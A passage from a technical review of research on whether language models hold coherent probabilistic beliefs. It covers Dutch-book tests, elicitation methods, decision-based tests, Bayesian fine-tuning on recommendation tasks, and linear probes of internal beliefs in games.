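|---|---|---|---|---|
| First hypothesis | 0.4 | 30% | 40% | 70% |
| Second hypothesis | 0.3 | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| Third hypothesis | 0.3 | 20% | 10% | 30% |
| Most probable answer | | 30% | 40% | 30% |
| Weighted average | | 21% | 25% | 46% |

If the model always writes its most probable answer, it gives 30% for A and 40% for B. It also gives 30% for "A or B", because two hypotheses agree on that number and together outweigh the first. Someone could then sell the model a $100 bet on A for $30 and one on B for $40, buy a $100 bet on "A or B" from it for $30, and make $40 whatever happened. A person with the same three hypotheses would average them and answer 21% for A, 25% for B and 46% for "A or B", which is the sum of the first two.

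Goldstein says that sampling an answer at random makes the problem worse. That is true for single answers, but the average of many sampled answers equals the bottom row of the table. The model in his example therefore gives incoherent individual answers that are perfectly coherent on average, as one would expect from noisy reports of a stable belief.

He anticipates something like this reply. He argues that an agent with noisy behaviour still counts as having beliefs if "beliefs plus noise" best explains what it does, but that a language model's behaviour is better explained by saying it follows its token probabilities. That conclusion seems hasty, because a lower-level explanation doesn't make a higher-level one useless. Researchers can test whether a single belief predicts a model's answers.

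The argument also holds only if the model divides its probability among several numbers it could write, with less than half on the leading hypothesis. Goldstein expects this of any text predictor, because training rewards spreading probability over many continuations. But a model that reasons first could calculate the weighted average and then write 21% almost every time.

In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) showed 15 models the last 60 daily returns of a stock and asked for the probability that the next day's return would fall in various ranges. They asked 14 questions per stock, each in a separate session. They measured incoherence as the profit per dollar staked that someone could guarantee by betting against the answers. This also equals the smallest adjustment that would make the answers coherent, where the size of an adjustment is the largest change to any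 one answer.

For GPT-OSS-120B, OpenAI's larger open-weight model, this adjustment averaged 0.002, or 0.2 percentage points, but it was at least 1 point for 6 of the 100 combinations of stock and day. For Mistral Small 3.2, the average was 0.199, or about 20 points. In five runs at a temperature of 1, 95% of GPT-OSS-120B's answers were identical every time, and averaging the runs helped only a little. The small variation between runs is hard to reconcile with either Goldstein's view or an explanation based on random noise.

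One of the worst cases suggests a simpler cause, miscounting. The model gave 40.00% and 38.33% to two neighbouring ranges and 81.67% to the two combined. These equal 24/60, 23/60 and 49/60, so the model probably counted days in the 60-day table and miscounted in at least one session. Supplying the counts reduced incoherence, but telling the model to count the days itself and then apply judgement increased it.

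Irrelevant remarks raised incoherence more, by about tenfold in the worst cases, which were a user's optimism and the remark "my gut says the probability is around 70%". Because the gut feeling accompanied questions about both an event and its opposite, a model that gave it any weight would give inconsistent answers. When all 14 questions came in one prompt, incoherence nearly vanished. Goldstein accepts that a model can be coherent within one conversation, and the Dutch-book tests described earlier found much the same.

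### Token probabilities and explicit answers

*Are language models rational?* (2024) makes a more basic objection to scoring a model's beliefs. It points out that a model's token probabilities are probabilities of text, not of propositions, so it is unclear what it would mean for a model to believe something to a degree of 30%.

In *Implicit Probabilistic Reasoning Does Not Reflect Explicit Answers in Large Language Models*, Mondal, Dolamic and colleagues (2024) gave a model the same facts as a multiple-choice question and as a sentence to finish. In one example, 18% of a hospital's staff work in surgical wards. Burnout affects 8% of surgical staff and 16% of other staff, while anxiety affects 13% and 10%, respectively. Sam works at the hospital, so Sam's chance of burnout is 0.18 × 8% + 0.82 × 16% = 14.6%, and Sam's chance of anxiety is 10.5%.

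Llama 3.3 70B put 99.96% of its probability on the correct option when asked how likely Sam was to have anxiety. When completing a sentence about what Sam was "most likely to suffer from", it put 99.08% on anxiety, although burnout is more likely. The calculation it then gave to justify this choice contradicted the choice.

The gap appeared in most of the ten open-weight models in the study's later version, which covers models released up to 2025. Many could answer questions about coins and dice but shifted their token probabilities after an irrelevant earlier throw. Every model put most of its probability on 2 when told that a die had landed on an even number below 3, but when the evidence left several outcomes possible, the models often favoured an unlikely one.

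Mondal and colleagues conclude that multiple-choice tests overstate how well models use probabilities when they write. That is fair, but Llama didn't give two conflicting probabilities for the same event. The multiple-choice question required one weighted average, whereas completing the sentence required calculating three and comparing them, with no room for working. After the words "most likely to suffer from", a perfect Bayesian would put all its probability on burnout, not 14.6%. Llama's 99.08% therefore means that it chose the wrong diagnosis, not that it believed Sam almost certainly had anxiety.

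### Answers at the ends of the scale

Jhang's October 2026 study compares two ways of asking for the same update. Each of its 240 items has an image caption, a statement about the scene, and two further sentences, one that makes the statement more likely and one that makes it less likely. The models gave the prior and each posterior in separate conversations. Jhang asked either for a single probability or for five estimates with weights, and took the weighted mean of the five. The second method is close to asking Goldstein's model to write down its three hypotheses so that someone else can average them.

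When asked directly, Qwen3 8B gave answers of at most 5% or at least 95% to 30% of questions, OLMo-2 7B to 42% and GPT-6.1 Sol to 25%. Priors this extreme leave little or no room to update in one direction. Asking for five estimates cut these shares to 4%, 5% and 14%, respectively.

If good updates had been hard to see because the answers were extreme, answers that didn't change before should now move in the right direction. The table shows how often they did. Sol was tested on half of the items.

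| | Moved the right way | Did not move | Moved the wrong way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B, one estimate | 66% | 20% | 15% |
| Qwen3 8B, five estimates | 66% | 5% | 29% |
| OLMo-2 7B, one estimate | 55% | 29% | 16% |
| OLMo-2 7B, five estimates | 59% | 1% | 41% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, one estimate | 83% | 8% | 9% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, five estimates | 87% | 3% | 10% |

Nearly all of Sol's extra movement was in the right direction, so direct questions had probably missed some real updates. The extra movement in the two small models was, on balance, almost all in the wrong direction. Their five estimates also varied more, with a typical standard deviation of 16 to 18 points compared with 8 for Sol, and the mean of five such scattered estimates will move a little regardless of the evidence.

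The average size of the updates fell as well. With one estimate, Qwen's probabilities moved 18.6 points in the right direction, averaged over both kinds of sentence. With five estimates, they moved 10.7 points using the mean, or about 14 using the estimate with the highest weight. The last two figures come from the same responses, so the choice of summary alone changed the measured update by about a third. Nobody knows which of the three figures is closest to Bayes' rule, because the items have no exact posterior.

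Asking for five estimates reduced the size of OLMo's updates from 20.0 points to 6.3, but Sol's only from 25.3 to 22.8. Across all 15 model set-ups in the main study, it reduced the share of extreme answers by 6.5 to 39 percentage points. The change in update size ranged from a decrease of 13.7 points to an increase of 0.5.

Jhang also changed how the new sentence was introduced, from "Here is something else you learned" to "Someone said that". Updates shrank by 2.0 points for Qwen, 4.8 for OLMo and 5.4 for Sol. Hearsay is weaker evidence, so a Bayesian should move less too, and the smaller updates shouldn't be counted as an elicitation error. The increase in moves in the wrong direction seems harder to justify. They became more common in all three models, rising from 16% to 22% for OLMo. For OLMo, hearsay also cut the effect of supporting sentences from 14.4 points to 4.7 but left the effect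 of opposing ones at about 26.

### What a choice adds to a stated probability

Yamin and colleagues compare a model's stated probability with its decisions. They use the condition from the first section, that once the stated probability is known, the decision should carry no further information about the truth.

Suppose a model gives 100 patients a 30% chance of having a disease and, in separate conversations, diagnoses 50 of them as ill. If the diagnoses depend only on the 30%, the model's preferences and chance, about 30% of the patients in each group, diagnosed and undiagnosed, should have the disease. If instead 40% of the diagnosed patients and 20% of the others have it, the diagnoses contain information that the 30% leaves out. In this sense, as Yamin and colleagues put it, such models must "know more than they say". Predicting the disease from the 30% alone gives an expected Brier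 score of 0.21, and adding the diagnosis lowers it to 0.20, an improvement of about 5%.

The model's preferences don't matter here, because a strong preference against missing cases makes it diagnose more patients without making it better at telling which patients are ill.

Yamin and colleagues ran the test on four medical tasks with 200 cases each and repeated it five times. The model could diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer. The table shows the percentage by which the decision reduced squared error in predicting the truth.

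| | Heart disease | Crying infants | Fever | Diabetes | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 18.4 | 6.3 | −0.1 | 0.0 | 6.2 |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 9.9 | 6.9 | 1.9 | 0.9 | 4.9 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 22.4 | −3.5 | 1.5 | 0.0 | 5.1 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 14.6 | 11.1 | 5.0 | 30.1 | 15.2 |

A statistical test rejected the condition in all 16 combinations, but the table shows that most of the violations were small. The averages for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning and for DeepSeek are also too uncertain to rule out zero. Llama's stated probabilities clearly left out a lot, as did every model's stated probabilities on heart disease.

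A model can fail this test without hiding anything. Rounding alone would cause a failure if a model wrote 30% for patients it would otherwise have put at 27% and 33%, then diagnosed more of the second group. Random variation in the written number could also cause one. Hiding, rounding and random variation are all elicitation errors, so failing by a wide margin supports the elicitation view. A pass is less useful as evidence, because an agent that states random probabilities and makes random decisions also passes, as would one that misreported its beliefs skilfully enough.

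Two further checks used only stated probabilities. In one, the prompt included a statement that answers would be scored by squared error, which should encourage honest reports. GPT-5's and DeepSeek's answers changed about as much as they did between runs of the ordinary prompt, but Llama's changed much more. The other check tested the martingale property, which requires a model's current probability to equal the average it expects to hold after learning one further fact about the patient. All the models usually violated this property by much more than a simple statistical model did, even those whose decisions matched their stated probabilities well.

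### Sixteen questions about one case

Two answers can disagree for many reasons, so *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) collected sixteen answers from each of nine models on every case: one numerical probability, two ratings on a scale and 13 yes-or-no decisions. There were 500 cases in each of three domains. The models judged whether a patient has chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf is secretly the werewolf, or which of two conditions in a social science experiment had the higher average result.

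Twelve of the decisions came in matched sets of three. A model might be told to act if the probability is above one third, told to treat a missed case as twice as bad as a false alarm, or offered a bet that wins two points if the event happens and loses one if it doesn't. All three should lead to the same choice.

Smolin and Wilder then assume that a single hidden number z, the model's belief about that case, lies behind all sixteen answers. The written probability varies randomly around z, and the chance of a yes to question j follows

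log-odds(yes) = αⱼ + βⱼ × log-odds(z)

with βⱼ positive, so a stronger belief always makes a yes more likely. They fit α and β on some cases, infer z for new cases from part of the answers, and predict the rest. If the answers have no common source, the predictions should fail.

For the most capable models, the predictions put 80% to 95% of pairs of cases in the right order, compared with 50% by chance. They also stayed accurate for a type of decision or a whole domain that had been left out of the fitting. Weaker models were much less predictable. Giving each case two hidden numbers instead of one made no detectable difference.

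This answers Goldstein's point about noise fairly directly. Each output comes from token probabilities, as he says, but for the best models one number per case predicts most of the outputs. Smolin and Wilder acknowledge that a sceptic could accept every result and still refuse to call that number a belief.

They also measured how much of this predictive power the single written probability provides. For example, if all the other answers together ranked 90% of pairs correctly and the written probability alone ranked 87%, it would provide 37/40, or about 93%, of the gain over chance (50%). The share was over 90% for the best models and much lower for weak models, whose beliefs were also less predictive overall.

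This result supports asking strong models for probabilities, but it weakens the elicitation view. If the written number contains nearly everything that guides a model's choices, the model is unlikely to have a much better estimate that it isn't reporting. However, the written numbers can rank cases correctly even if their scale is distorted. For example, a model that doubled all its log-odds when writing them down would still rank every case correctly.

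Smolin and Wilder used the matched decisions to calculate the level of z at which each model becomes more likely to act than not, on the same scale as its written probabilities. GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest of three models they compare in detail, came close to the levels in its instructions. Qwen3 32B and Gemma 3 4B were further off, and their levels depended on the framing. For example, weaker models often needed a higher probability before they would place a bet. That could be risk aversion, but it means their beliefs can't be inferred directly from their bets.

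In another experiment, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 each reasoned about a case five separate times and gave a probability several times after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in answers to the same case came from differences in the reasoning, so the variation wasn't all reporting noise. This suggests that a model has no single belief about a case before it reasons, and that averaging over runs mixes different beliefs.

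### Belief loss and optimisation residual

None of the medical or Werewolf cases comes with stated likelihoods. Sun and colleagues use problems with a known posterior and a stated cost for each mistake, so they can separate the harm done by a wrong probability from the harm done by a wrong choice. Regret is the extra expected cost of the model's decision compared with the best one. They split it into

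regret = belief loss + optimisation residual

Belief loss measures how much worse it is to act on the model's reported probability than on the exact posterior. The optimisation residual measures how much worse the model's choice is than acting on its report.

In the earlier example of the two rain forecasters, the exact posterior is 0.775 and the model reports 0.90. Suppose cancelling the concert on a dry day carries a loss of 8, and going ahead on a wet day carries a loss of 2. The expected loss is 0.225 × 8 = 1.80 for cancelling and 0.775 × 2 = 1.55 for going ahead, so going ahead is the better choice. Cancelling is better only when the probability of rain is above 0.8, so a model that acted on its report of 0.90 would cancel, and its belief loss would be 1.80 − 1.55 = 0.25. The last row of the table uses equal losses of 5, which put the threshold at 0.5.

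| Threshold | Model's choice | Belief loss | Optimisation residual | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | Cancel | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 0.8 | Go ahead | 0.25 | −0.25 | 0 |
| 0.5 | Go ahead | 0 | 2.75 | 2.75 |

The negative residual in the second row is the most relevant to this dispute. A model that reports 0.90 but acts as if the probability were lower may have a better estimate than the one it reported, or the result may be due to chance.

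In the main benchmark, the model is given a table of past cases with up to five yes-or-no features and must judge a new case. With no features or one, GPT-5.5 at medium reasoning had zero regret at all nine thresholds, as did Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro at high reasoning. As features were added, the regret that appeared in models like these was mostly belief loss. GPT-5.5 without reasoning, by contrast, had large optimisation residuals even on the easiest problems. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite's residual also grew when its reasoning was cut from high to minimal.

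To find out why, Sun and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 the probability and asked only for the decision. It reliably chose correctly with medium reasoning, but did so 87% to 90% of the time without reasoning, so some of its bad decisions had nothing to do with its beliefs. Inferring a model's probabilities from its choices can therefore be misleading, at least with reasoning off.

A badly elicited probability adds to belief loss just as a badly inferred one does, so belief loss alone can't settle the dispute. Some of the loss may also be unfair to the models. The true probability in these problems depends only on how many features are present, but this isn't in the prompt. A model that used only past cases with exactly the same features would get a different but defensible answer. When Sun and colleagues scored the models against answers calculated this way, belief loss fell.

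### Training beliefs and decisions separately

If stated probabilities and decisions depend on the same belief, improving that belief should improve both. Sun and colleagues tested this with reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to make highly rewarded answers more likely. They trained copies of Qwen3 8B on the tabular problems, hail forecasts and clinical notes. They rewarded one copy for its probabilities, using 1 minus the excess Brier score as the reward, and another for its decisions.

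Training on probabilities reduced belief loss in all three domains but did much less to improve decisions made in separate conversations. The decisions improved more when the model stated its probability first and could still see it while choosing. Training on decisions improved the decisions considerably but the stated probabilities only slightly, and most of the gain in decisions disappeared when the model had to state a probability before choosing.

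A copy trained on a mixture of separate probability and decision questions improved at both, in either format. A fourth copy was rewarded for stating an accurate probability and then choosing consistently with it in the same conversation. It was among the best in that format, but its gains shrank when the two questions came separately. Llama 3.1 8B showed broadly the same pattern. Within a format, the gains carried over to thresholds left out of training. The decision gains from decision-only and mixed training also carried over to problems with a third option, to defer.

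These results don't fit well with the idea that a small model has one belief, which each question measures more or less accurately. Training seems to have improved two partly separate skills. The model may still have had a single belief that training on probabilities only taught it to report better, in which case we would expect its decisions to improve little. But then training on decisions would have worked mainly by improving how the model used its belief, and it is odd that so much of this gain vanished once the model had written the belief down.

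### What a change of wording can prove

Suppose a model answers 0.90 to one wording of the two-forecaster problem and 0.65 to another. The average is 0.775, exactly the right posterior. The model may hold this belief, with each wording distorting its answer, but two unrelated errors could produce the same numbers. One wording might lead the model to multiply the evidence too strongly, and the other might lead it to average the forecasters' track records. Each answer would then come from a faulty inference, with no underlying belief for the wordings to distort.

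When two wordings of a question get different probabilities from a model, the difference shows measurement error only if a stable belief lies behind both answers and the prompts differ only in wording. Adding "someone said that" changes the evidence, and asking for a bare number instead of an explanation changes how much the model can calculate.

Agreement between answers is weaker evidence of a shared belief when the answers are correct, because correct answers would agree anyway. Two calculators, for example, give the same answer without sharing a belief. Strong models are more accurate, so accuracy may explain some of the agreement that Smolin and Wilder found. Shared mistakes would be stronger evidence. If a model overestimates a particular patient's risk when asked for a number, and also when offered a bet or a choice of treatment, a common estimate is the natural explanation. The wording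 of any one question would also be unlikely to explain the mistake.

The elicitation view applies only when a model has a stable belief and its stated probability fails to capture it, and these two conditions rarely seem to occur together. The strongest models behave most as if they had stable beliefs, but their stated probabilities capture most of what guides their choices. When such a model states a wrong probability, the cause is more likely to be bad inference or a wrong assumption about the problem than a failure to report its belief accurately. Weak models' stated probabilities leave out more of what guides their choices, but these models also show less sign of having a stable belief to report.

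The clearest exceptions come from questions that require almost no inference. The pretrained-only models that Gupta and colleagues tested kept favouring heads whatever bias the prompt stated. If a model can't reproduce a probability given in its prompt, it will appear to update badly even if its inference is perfect.

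## Training models to update and reading their internal states

Besides rewording questions, researchers who can download a model can retrain it to update better. They can also inspect the numbers it computes while producing an answer and look for a good posterior that doesn't appear in its output.

### Learning which flights a user likes

*Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, 2025) has models act as a booking assistant for a simulated user. In each of five rounds, the model sees the departure time, duration, number of stops and price of three flights and recommends one. The user then reveals which flight they wanted but never states any preferences, so the model has to infer them from these choices. After each round, the researchers test the model on 100 new sets of flights without giving it the answers.

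Each user has a weight of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1 for each feature, where −1 for price means a strong preference for cheap flights. With four features, there are 5⁴ − 1 = 624 possible users, excluding the one whose weights are all zero. A user multiplies each feature of a flight, scaled from 0 to 1, by its weight, adds up the results and picks the flight with the highest total.

This makes it possible to compute an exact posterior, which Qiu and colleagues do with a program they call the Bayesian assistant. It starts with all 624 users equally likely. A choice has a likelihood of 1 for every user who would have made it and 0 for the others, so each round eliminates some users and leaves the rest equally likely. The program then recommends the flight with the highest average total among the remaining users.

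| Recommendations matching the user's choice | After one round | After five rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 37% | 37% |
| Llama 3 8B | 36% | 38% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 37% | 37% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 42% | 49% |
| Llama 3 70B | 45% | 58% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 40% | 42% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | 51% |
| People | 39% | 47% |
| Bayesian assistant | 58% | 81% |

Random guessing gets 33%. The small models barely beat that and hardly improved after the first round, while Llama 3 70B gained 13 points. The 720 people who played the assistant gained 8 points, more than most of the models. Qiu and colleagues treat 81% as the best any system could do, which is only approximately true because a flight that a minority of users love can have the highest average total without being the most likely choice.

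Gemma 2 9B also improved little when it was asked to reason in steps, when the flights were described only in numbers, or when it played 30 rounds. Another check suggests that it had trouble choosing suitable flights as well as updating. When the prompt included the user's preferences, which left nothing to infer, the accuracy of its recommendations rose only from 37% to 38%. A model that can't use known preferences to choose a flight will fail this test however well it updates.

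To separate inferring a user's preferences from using them to make recommendations, Qiu and colleagues asked the models questions such as "on a scale of 1 to 5, what is my preference for price?" and fed the answers into the Bayesian assistant's decision rule. This raised accuracy after five rounds from 37% to 48% for Gemma and from 51% to 57% for Gemini 1.5 Pro, so both models could infer more about the user than they used in their recommendations. Gemini's 57% is still slightly below the Bayesian assistant's accuracy after one round. For Qwen 2.5 7B, the method gave 34%, about the same as guessing.

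### Training on guesses and on correct answers

Qiu and colleagues then fine-tuned the three smallest models on 6,240 conversations, ten for each simulated user. They trained one copy of each model to imitate an assistant that always recommended the flight the user wanted, and another to imitate the Bayesian assistant, which often recommended the wrong flight, especially in the early rounds.

| Accuracy after five rounds | Before training | Trained on correct answers | Trained on Bayesian guesses |
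|---|---|---|---|
| Flights: Gemma | 37% | 61% | 76% |
| Flights: Llama | 38% | 62% | 75% |
| Flights: Qwen | 37% | 53% | 68% |
| Hotels: Gemma | 37% | 53% | 66% |
| Hotels: Llama | 41% | 56% | 65% |
| Hotels: Qwen | 36% | 48% | 59% |
| Web shopping: Gemma | 54% | 61% | 73% |
| Web shopping: Llama | 59% | 63% | 70% |
| Web shopping: Qwen | 43% | 66% | 69% |

To explain why wrong guesses would teach a model more than correct answers, *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians* (van Steenkiste and Linzen, 2026), a summary by two of Qiu's co-authors, suggests that imitating the guesses teaches the model to "maintain uncertainty". A simpler explanation is that early correct answers depend on preferences that the conversation hasn't revealed yet.

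Suppose that 60% of the possible users consistent with the choices so far would pick flight 1, 30% flight 2 and 10% flight 3. The Bayesian assistant always gives the same recommendation in this situation, say flight 1. The correct answer varies from user to user, and in five such conversations there is a 32% chance that flight 1 won't be correct more often than each of the other flights. A model trained on correct answers is therefore often penalised for making the best possible inference, and it may learn patterns that fit the answers only by chance.

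With unlimited data, training on correct answers should produce better probabilities than training on the guesses. Training penalises the model by the logarithmic score, which is proper, so a model trained on correct answers should eventually assign 60%, 30% and 10% to the three flights. A model trained on the guesses should end up giving flight 1 a probability of 100%, which, as a forecast of the user's choice, has an excess Brier score of 0.26, summed over the three flights. The advantage of the guesses is therefore that they remove noise from the training data, but they also hide how uncertain the teacher was. Noise may not fully explain this advantage, though, since Qiu and colleagues saw no significant improvement with more training examples.

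The models tested on hotels and shopping were trained only on flights. The hotel task has the same structure as the flight task, while the shopping task uses real product descriptions and has no exact posterior. The shopping improvements show that the models learned to make better use of a customer's earlier choices, but not necessarily that they learned Bayes' rule. More direct evidence comes from how the models responded to informative choices. For example, a choice between two flights that differ only in price is strong evidence of the user's attitude to price. Untrained Gemma did not respond to how informative the choices were, but both trained copies did, especially the one trained on Bayesian guesses.

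Training on recommendations also improved the models' answers to direct questions about preferences, although the training data contained no such questions. When the models trained on the guesses, the accuracy of recommendations calculated from those answers rose from 48% to 72% for Gemma and from 47% to 72% for Llama. Training seems to have improved a belief that both kinds of answer share. In the reinforcement learning of Sun and colleagues, by contrast, training on decisions did little to improve stated probabilities. Qwen's results were closer to Sun's, since its recommendations improved by 31 points but its answers about preferences improved by only 2.

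When 500 people acted as users, their choices did not always match the preferences they had stated. The Bayesian assistant's likelihoods give such choices zero probability, so one careless choice can permanently rule out the user's true preferences. Models trained on the assistant's guesses predicted these people's choices better than the assistant did. As with the overconfident rain forecaster, exact Bayesian updating with a wrong likelihood did worse than an approximation.

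### What a linear probe can find

A language model processes text through a stack of layers, each of which computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers fit to these activations. If h is the list of activations at one layer, the probe estimates

probabilities = softmax(W × h + c)

where W and c are the numbers that the researchers fit, and softmax turns any set of scores into probabilities that add up to 1. They fit the probe on some conversations and test it on others, without changing the model. If the probe can predict the user's attitude to price, information about that attitude is present in the activations.

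Researchers keep the probe simple because a powerful one could work out the user's preferences itself from a record of the conversation. But even a simple probe can find information that the model doesn't use. A model that reads about a flight's price will have the price somewhere in its activations, whether or not the price affects its recommendation. To test whether the model uses this information, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the answer changes. A probe can also miss information that the model stores in a more complicated form, so a failed probe doesn't prove that a belief is absent.

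### Beliefs inside the trained models

*Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) analyzes Qiu's models in this way. It sets out four requirements for a Bayesian decision maker, each harder to meet than the last. The results below are for Gemma.

| Requirement | Measure | Trained on guesses | Trained on correct answers |
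|---|---|---|---|
| It acts like a Bayesian | Share of recommendations matching the Bayesian assistant's ("Bayes accuracy") | 0.84 | 0.69 |
| It represents the right beliefs | KL divergence of the probed belief after four rounds from the exact one (lower is better) | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| It acts on those beliefs | Correct response when researchers replace the belief (0.5 if it never changes its recommendation) | 0.77 | 0.52 |
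| It turns beliefs into choices as a Bayesian would | Bayes accuracy gained by applying the exact decision rule to the probed belief | 0.02 | 0.09 |

For the second requirement, the probes estimated the exact posterior for each preference. Up to about layer 15 of Gemma's 42 layers, they did no better than treating every preference as equally likely (a divergence of 0.62 to 0.77, depending on the feature). Beliefs became readable between layers 15 and 25 in both trained copies. A similar probe could partly recover the size of the latest update, with a correlation of 0.59 for the copy trained on guesses and 0.53 for the other. In untrained Gemma, the probes recovered almost nothing at any layer.

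To test the third requirement, Tsvilodub and colleagues replaced the model's belief with one taken from other conversations. They averaged the activations from the 500 conversations in which the exact posterior most strongly favoured one preference, such as short flights. They then mixed this average in equal parts with the activations of a different conversation, across eight layers and the 32 tokens after the user's feedback. They gave the Bayesian assistant the same new belief, which changed its recommendation in about a third of cases. The score of 0.77 is the average of how often the model switched to the right flight when it should have and how often it kept its recommendation when it should have. Random changes of the same size to the activations had almost no effect.

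The experiment also shows a limit of probes. In Gemma's top layers, they could still read the belief, but replacing it there no longer changed the recommendation.

Tsvilodub and colleagues swapped beliefs between the two trained copies. The score of the copy trained on guesses fell from 0.77 to 0.61 when it received the other copy's beliefs, and the other copy's score rose from 0.52 to 0.61 (the detailed results give its starting score as 0.54). Better beliefs therefore explain part of the advantage of the copy trained on guesses. Tsvilodub and colleagues attribute the rest to how each copy turns a belief into a recommendation. That is plausible, but they chose the layers and tokens that worked best for the copy trained on guesses, and the other copy may store its beliefs slightly differently.

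The fourth test is the basis for the claim that the trained model is as Bayesian as its beliefs allow. The researchers read the model's belief with a probe and used the Bayesian assistant's rule to work out the best recommendation for that belief. These recommendations had a Bayes accuracy of 0.86, compared with 0.84 for the model's own. So the model makes nearly full use of its beliefs, and most of its remaining errors seem to come from slightly wrong beliefs. For the copy trained on correct answers, the same procedure raised accuracy from 0.69 to 0.78, which means that copy failed to use some of what it had inferred.

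A better probe might find a more accurate belief, which would mean the model loses more than the test suggests. The claim also doesn't hold for every model. Llama's results were similar to Gemma's, with gains of 0.03 and 0.10, but Qwen gained 0.07 when trained on guesses and 0.06 when trained on correct answers, and replacing its beliefs had almost no effect on its recommendations.

Comparing these results with Qiu's gives a rough check on the models' probabilities. The Gemma copy trained on guesses gave its chosen flight an average token probability of 74%, close to its accuracy of 76%. The copy trained on correct answers averaged 72% but was right only 61% of the time. It was clearly overconfident, although correct answers should in theory have taught it better probabilities. The close match for the copy trained on guesses may be partly luck, because Qiu's team made only one pass through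 the training data, and more training on single guesses would tend to push the probabilities towards 100%.

Tsvilodub and colleagues also tested whether the model updates a running posterior or reconsiders all the evidence at the end, by blocking its access to parts of the earlier text. When the model could use only the latest feedback for each recommendation, Bayes accuracy fell from 0.84 to 0.56. When it could use all the feedback for the final recommendation but not for intermediate ones, accuracy fell to 0.68. The model therefore seems to rely more on going back over the whole conversation than on a running posterior. An agent that deleted old messages to save space would probably update worse, even if it had already processed them.

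### Internal and stated beliefs in strategic games

Qiu's models were trained for the task that the probes examined. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) probed Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B, which had no such training. The models played repeated games with two actions, a simplified form of poker, and The Chameleon, a party game in which players try to identify the one person who doesn't know a secret word.

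In one version of the repeated game, the opponent is one of two types. The prompt might describe a first type that plays action A 28% of the time and a second type that plays it 63% of the time. If the opponent plays A, the likelihood ratio is 0.63/0.28 = 2.25 in favour of the second type, so a Bayesian who gave that type a 50% chance should move to 69%. Sobotka and colleagues compared the correct change in log-odds at each round with the change in the probabilities from a probe and with the change in the model's stated belief. They used the correlation measure of Imran and colleagues and the slope, which is 1 if updates are the right size.

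In the early rounds, internal beliefs followed Bayes' rule much more closely than stated beliefs did. Both then deteriorated, especially the internal beliefs. Their correlation fell below half its starting value by round 10 of the repeated games and by the third turn of the other two games. Nothing in Sobotka and colleagues' account suggests that the early advantage of internal beliefs lasts through long play.

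The slope for Llama's internal beliefs started near 1 and later fell below it, so the model increasingly under-updated. At a slope of 0.5, for example, seeing the opponent play A would move a model from 50% to only 60%, an excess Brier score of 0.009. Random error in the probe can't easily explain the falling slope, because the prompt states the likelihoods and the correct update is therefore exact. (In poker and The Chameleon, the likelihoods come from the models' own token probabilities, so noise could flatten the slope.)

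One possible explanation is that the model tracks the share of the opponent's moves that are A instead of adding up the evidence. Another A raises that share from 1/2 to 2/3 early on, but only from 5/10 to 6/11 later, while the correct change in log-odds is the same each time. A model that relied on the share would update less and less as the game went on.

Sobotka and colleagues also compared the models' internal and stated beliefs with the truth. Internal beliefs were more accurate than stated ones for four of the five hidden quantities, including the opponent's strategy and secret card. The exception was the secret word in The Chameleon, where they had to use a cruder method than a fitted probe.

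The comparison favours the probes, because the researchers fitted them to thousands of games with known answers but did no such fitting for the models' stated beliefs. Fitting a probe can correct a consistent bias that remains in the stated beliefs, so a fairer test would apply a fitted correction to those as well. However, a linear predictor fitted directly to the game's history and payoffs was nearly as good as the probes at estimating the opponent's strategy, but no better than chance at identifying the opponent's type, so the activations must contain some inference by the model.

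### Unreported beliefs and missing ones

The results from strategic games suggest that elicitation causes some of the measured error. If a probe can extract a better estimate from a model's activations than the model states, some of the error in the stated probability arises after the model has made the inference. Qiu's direct questions also support this, because the models' answers contained information about users that their recommendations had not reflected.

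The results for untrained Gemma support the opposite view, that the model hasn't made a good inference. Probes found almost no belief about the user when it was recommending flights, so better wording could have recovered little at that point. But Gemma's direct answers about preferences were better than chance. This is likely because it can work out a rough estimate when asked, but doesn't do so on its own while choosing a flight. If so, the question prompts the inference as well as measuring it, and it is hard to tell whether the error comes from inference or elicitation.

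Models can also fail to act on beliefs they hold and report. In about 95% of Sobotka's repeated games, the model would have earned more by choosing the best action for its probed belief than it did. The same pattern held for its stated beliefs. One cause was a preference for the letter A. Llama often gave the best action a probability above 90% when it was labeled A, but a much lower one when it was labeled B. A researcher who inferred Llama's beliefs from its choices would have mistaken this preference for a belief about the opponent.

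All of these models are small or old by late 2026 standards. Probing requires access to activations, which the developers of the strongest models don't provide, so Sobotka and colleagues could test only the stated beliefs of GPT-5.4 mini, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. These models' updates also became less Bayesian over long games, though more slowly in GPT-5 and Claude, which reasoned in writing before answering. Qiu and colleagues leave open whether their training would help reasoning models. Reasoning models can write down a prior and a likelihood and calculate with them, so a probe applied just before a one-word answer might miss most of how they update.
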